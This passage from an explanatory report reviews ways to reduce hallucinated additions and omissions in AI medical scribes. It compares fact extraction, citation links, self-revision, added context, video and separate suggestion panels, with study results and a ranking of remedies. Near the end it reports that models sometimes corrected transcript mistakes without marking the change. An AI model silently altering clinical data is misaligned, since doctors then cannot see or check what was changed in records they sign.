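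Asgari and colleagues tried this, and it was the worst change in their experiments. Hallucinations rose from nine to 54, and major omissions nearly doubled. The list can contain mistakes, which the model then copies. A short fact may also lose its context, such as whether the doctor had decided on a treatment or was only considering it.

The method seems to work better in *ASCRIBE*. The model lists each fact with a short supporting passage from the transcript and one of six levels of clinical importance, then writes the note from both the list and the full transcript. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this produced more faithful and more complete notes than asking the model to think step by step. Compared with ordinary instructions, it improved completeness by up to 10.3 points.

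The two results may differ because the later models are much better at extracting facts, or because they could still consult the transcript while writing. Step-by-step reasoning is fairly easy to beat, since Faisal and others have found that reasoning can make clinical notes worse. The comparison with ordinary instructions is more useful to a developer, but there Kalavantavanich and colleagues emphasise a gain in completeness, which may not mean fewer additions.

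A scribe can also show the doctor the passage that supports each sentence of the note. The instructions in *AegisVox* (2026) require the model to cite at least one extracted fact for every item in the note and to copy the supporting quote exactly. They also forbid the model from inferring missing diagnoses, examinations, tests, treatments or recommendations.

In the invented note, "Dietary advice given" and "Chest clear" would have no passage to cite, so the model should leave them out. A link from "Blood test done" would take the doctor to their own request for a test, which would make the mistake obvious. "Suspected type 2 diabetes" is a harder case because the model could cite the patient's thirst. That would explain where the suggestion came from, but would not show that the doctor suspected diabetes.

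There is little independent evidence that links help doctors catch additions. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a pilot in which summaries of heart failure patients' records linked key details to the original documents. Physicians using these summaries often finished their review tasks faster and were no less accurate. That is encouraging, but finding information in an old record is a different task from checking a new note. Links in a scribe's note also stop working once someone deletes the transcript, which NHS England allows after the doctor has signed the note.

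### Checking and revising the draft

Asking a model to check its own draft is simple, but it may not reduce additions. In Seethakantha and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 removed most of the contradictions when it revised its summaries, but ended up with more unsupported facts. Unsupported statements about medicines rose from one to six.

| Version of the summaries | Unsupported facts | Contradictions |
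|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21 | 8 |
| Revised without a detector | 29 | 2 |
| Revised with a detector that matches medical terms | 24 | 1 |
| Revised with a language model as the detector | 17 | 5 |

Only the last method reduced unsupported facts. The instructions for all the revisions also told the model to add important information missing from the draft, which may explain why the other two methods increased unsupported facts.

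*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a system that checks each sentence of a draft against the source, rewrites only those with weak support, and repeats this until the summary stabilises. Twenty-three people, mostly without medical degrees, compared three original drafts with the revised versions. On a scale from 1 (no hallucination) to 5 (severe), the original drafts had average ratings between 3.7 and 4.1, and the revised versions averaged about 2.

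The researchers chose drafts that contained hallucinations, so an ordinary draft would have less room to improve. The difference was much smaller on a larger collection of hospital notes. There, an LLM judge gave *AgenticSum* a hallucination score of 1.88, compared with 2.11 for Llama 3.2 on its own. Its completeness score was slightly higher, so the corrections did not seem to remove much useful content.

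Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, revised drafts for the opposite purpose, to restore what the scribe had left out. Their software extracts medical concepts from the transcript and looks for any missing from the draft. It gives a language model a list of these concepts, with up to two supporting passages for each. The model must add a sentence for every concept the passages support and cite the passages it used.

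The researchers tested this on 45 rehabilitation sessions and 40 simulated consultations. In every comparison, the revised notes contained more of what the clinicians had written, by 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points when the researchers counted individual claims. But the revisions also added a lot of new text. Across three models, the revisions of the rehabilitation notes added 4,703 claims, or about 35 per note. An LLM judge found support in the transcript for 75% of them.

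The remaining quarter comes to almost nine claims per note. Some are probably true, because the judge may have missed the support in a long transcript, and the researchers could not separate the judge's mistakes from real fabrications. But even if only one in five is a fabrication, the revision adds nearly two fabrications per note. The researchers estimate that it restores about one claim per note that the therapist had thought worth writing down.

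Revising for completeness therefore probably introduces additions, even when the model has to cite its sources. A developer who uses this method should check the new sentences separately before the doctor receives the note, although that check will also produce false alarms and misses.

### Giving the scribe more context

A scribe is less likely to make up a fact that it can look up. Access to the patient's record should prevent many of the invented names and sexes in *One note in three*, but the scribe can also copy an old finding from the record into today's note.

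A record cannot supply what the clinician sees and does during the visit. In the rehabilitation sessions that Hossain and colleagues studied, the transcript supported fewer than half of the claims in the therapists' notes. The therapists had watched how patients walked and measured how far they went, often without saying what they observed.

A camera can capture some of this. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) had ten pharmacists use smart glasses to record simulated interviews about people's medicines, with the packets in view. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote up 100 of the interviews twice, once from the video and once from the sound alone.

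It recorded 98% of 2,160 details correctly with video and 81% from sound alone. Omissions fell from 358 to 10. Wrong entries fell from 52 to 36, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison also favours video somewhat, because the researchers had refined their instructions using video recordings.

Of the 46 errors that remained with video, 36 were wrong content, and a doctor who had learned to look mainly for gaps would miss them. Most were misreadings, such as nine wrong dates of birth and several mix-ups between combination pills. One record listed no known allergies for a person allergic to prawns. Only one error was clearly an addition. The model gave pain as the reason for a medicine, although nobody had mentioned pain.

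Video works well against omissions in this task, but there is little evidence that it reduces additions. It might help with an invented examination if the patient is in the room, because the recording would show whether the doctor used a stethoscope. It would not show what the doctor heard, and it would not help with the invented telephone call.

Cameras would also make consent harder to get. Verma and colleagues point out that even a microphone on an open ward picks up other staff and families, who may not have agreed to the recording.

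### Keeping suggestions outside the note

The software could also put its own suggestions in a separate panel beside the note. For the invented call, the note would record the symptoms and the request for a blood test. The panel would suggest type 2 diabetes, list the tiredness and thirst as the reasons, and let the doctor accept or reject the suggestion.

The main advantage of the panel is that an inferred diagnosis stays out of the note unless the doctor accepts it, whereas one written directly into the note remains if a busy doctor does nothing. With the panel, the doctor also knows that the idea came from the software.

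Nobody seems to have tested directly whether this reduces additions in signed notes. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) comes closest, with a scribe that asks the clinician a short question about a gap instead of guessing. In the simulation, a language model played the clinician and answered from the transcript and the finished note, so the results can't show whether a real doctor would answer carefully at the end of a full clinic.

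For line (b), it may be better for the scribe to ask a question than to suggest a diagnosis. A doctor who reads "type 2 diabetes" may be drawn towards that answer, while "What do you suspect?" leaves the thinking to the doctor. But each question takes time, and a scribe that asks too many will lose much of its appeal.

The same approach would suit corrections. Verma and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes corrected mistakes in the transcript without marking the change. The corrections they saw seemed right, but they consider unmarked changes to clinical data a potential safety risk and suggest flagging them.

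A suggestions panel is the safer design, but suppliers have a reason to avoid it. It would make the scribe a medical device in Britain and Australia, which could cost them more.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The remedies below are ranked by how strong the evidence is that they reduce additions, so a remedy that mainly reduces omissions ranks low even if it does that very well.

| Rank | Remedy | Evidence on additions | What happened to omissions |
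|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training on faithful text | Fewer unsupported statements in several small models, including in clinicians' counts | No increase where researchers measured them |
| 2 | Revising passages that a detector flags | A modest fall with one detector and a slight rise with another | Completeness scores did not fall in *AgenticSum* |
| 3 | Instructions and templates | Small or uncertain changes that vary with the model | Large falls with some prompts |
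| 4 | Extracting facts first | Much worse with GPT-4, more promising with newer models | Much worse with GPT-4, better with newer models |
| 5 | Video | No statistically significant fall | A very large fall in one simulated task |
| 6 | Separate suggestions or questions | No direct test | Unknown |

Separate suggestions come last only because evidence on them is missing. They address line (b) most directly, since they let the doctor decide whether the diagnosis belongs in the note. A supplier could test them by giving doctors the same drafts, with the diagnosis either in the Assessment or in a panel beside it.

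Training has the best evidence for reducing additions, but a hospital usually cannot retrain a scribe it has bought. It may be able to change the template, and could start by removing compulsory headings for examinations and diagnoses. It should then compare the new notes with recordings, because a change that helped one model in the intensive care study made another much worse.
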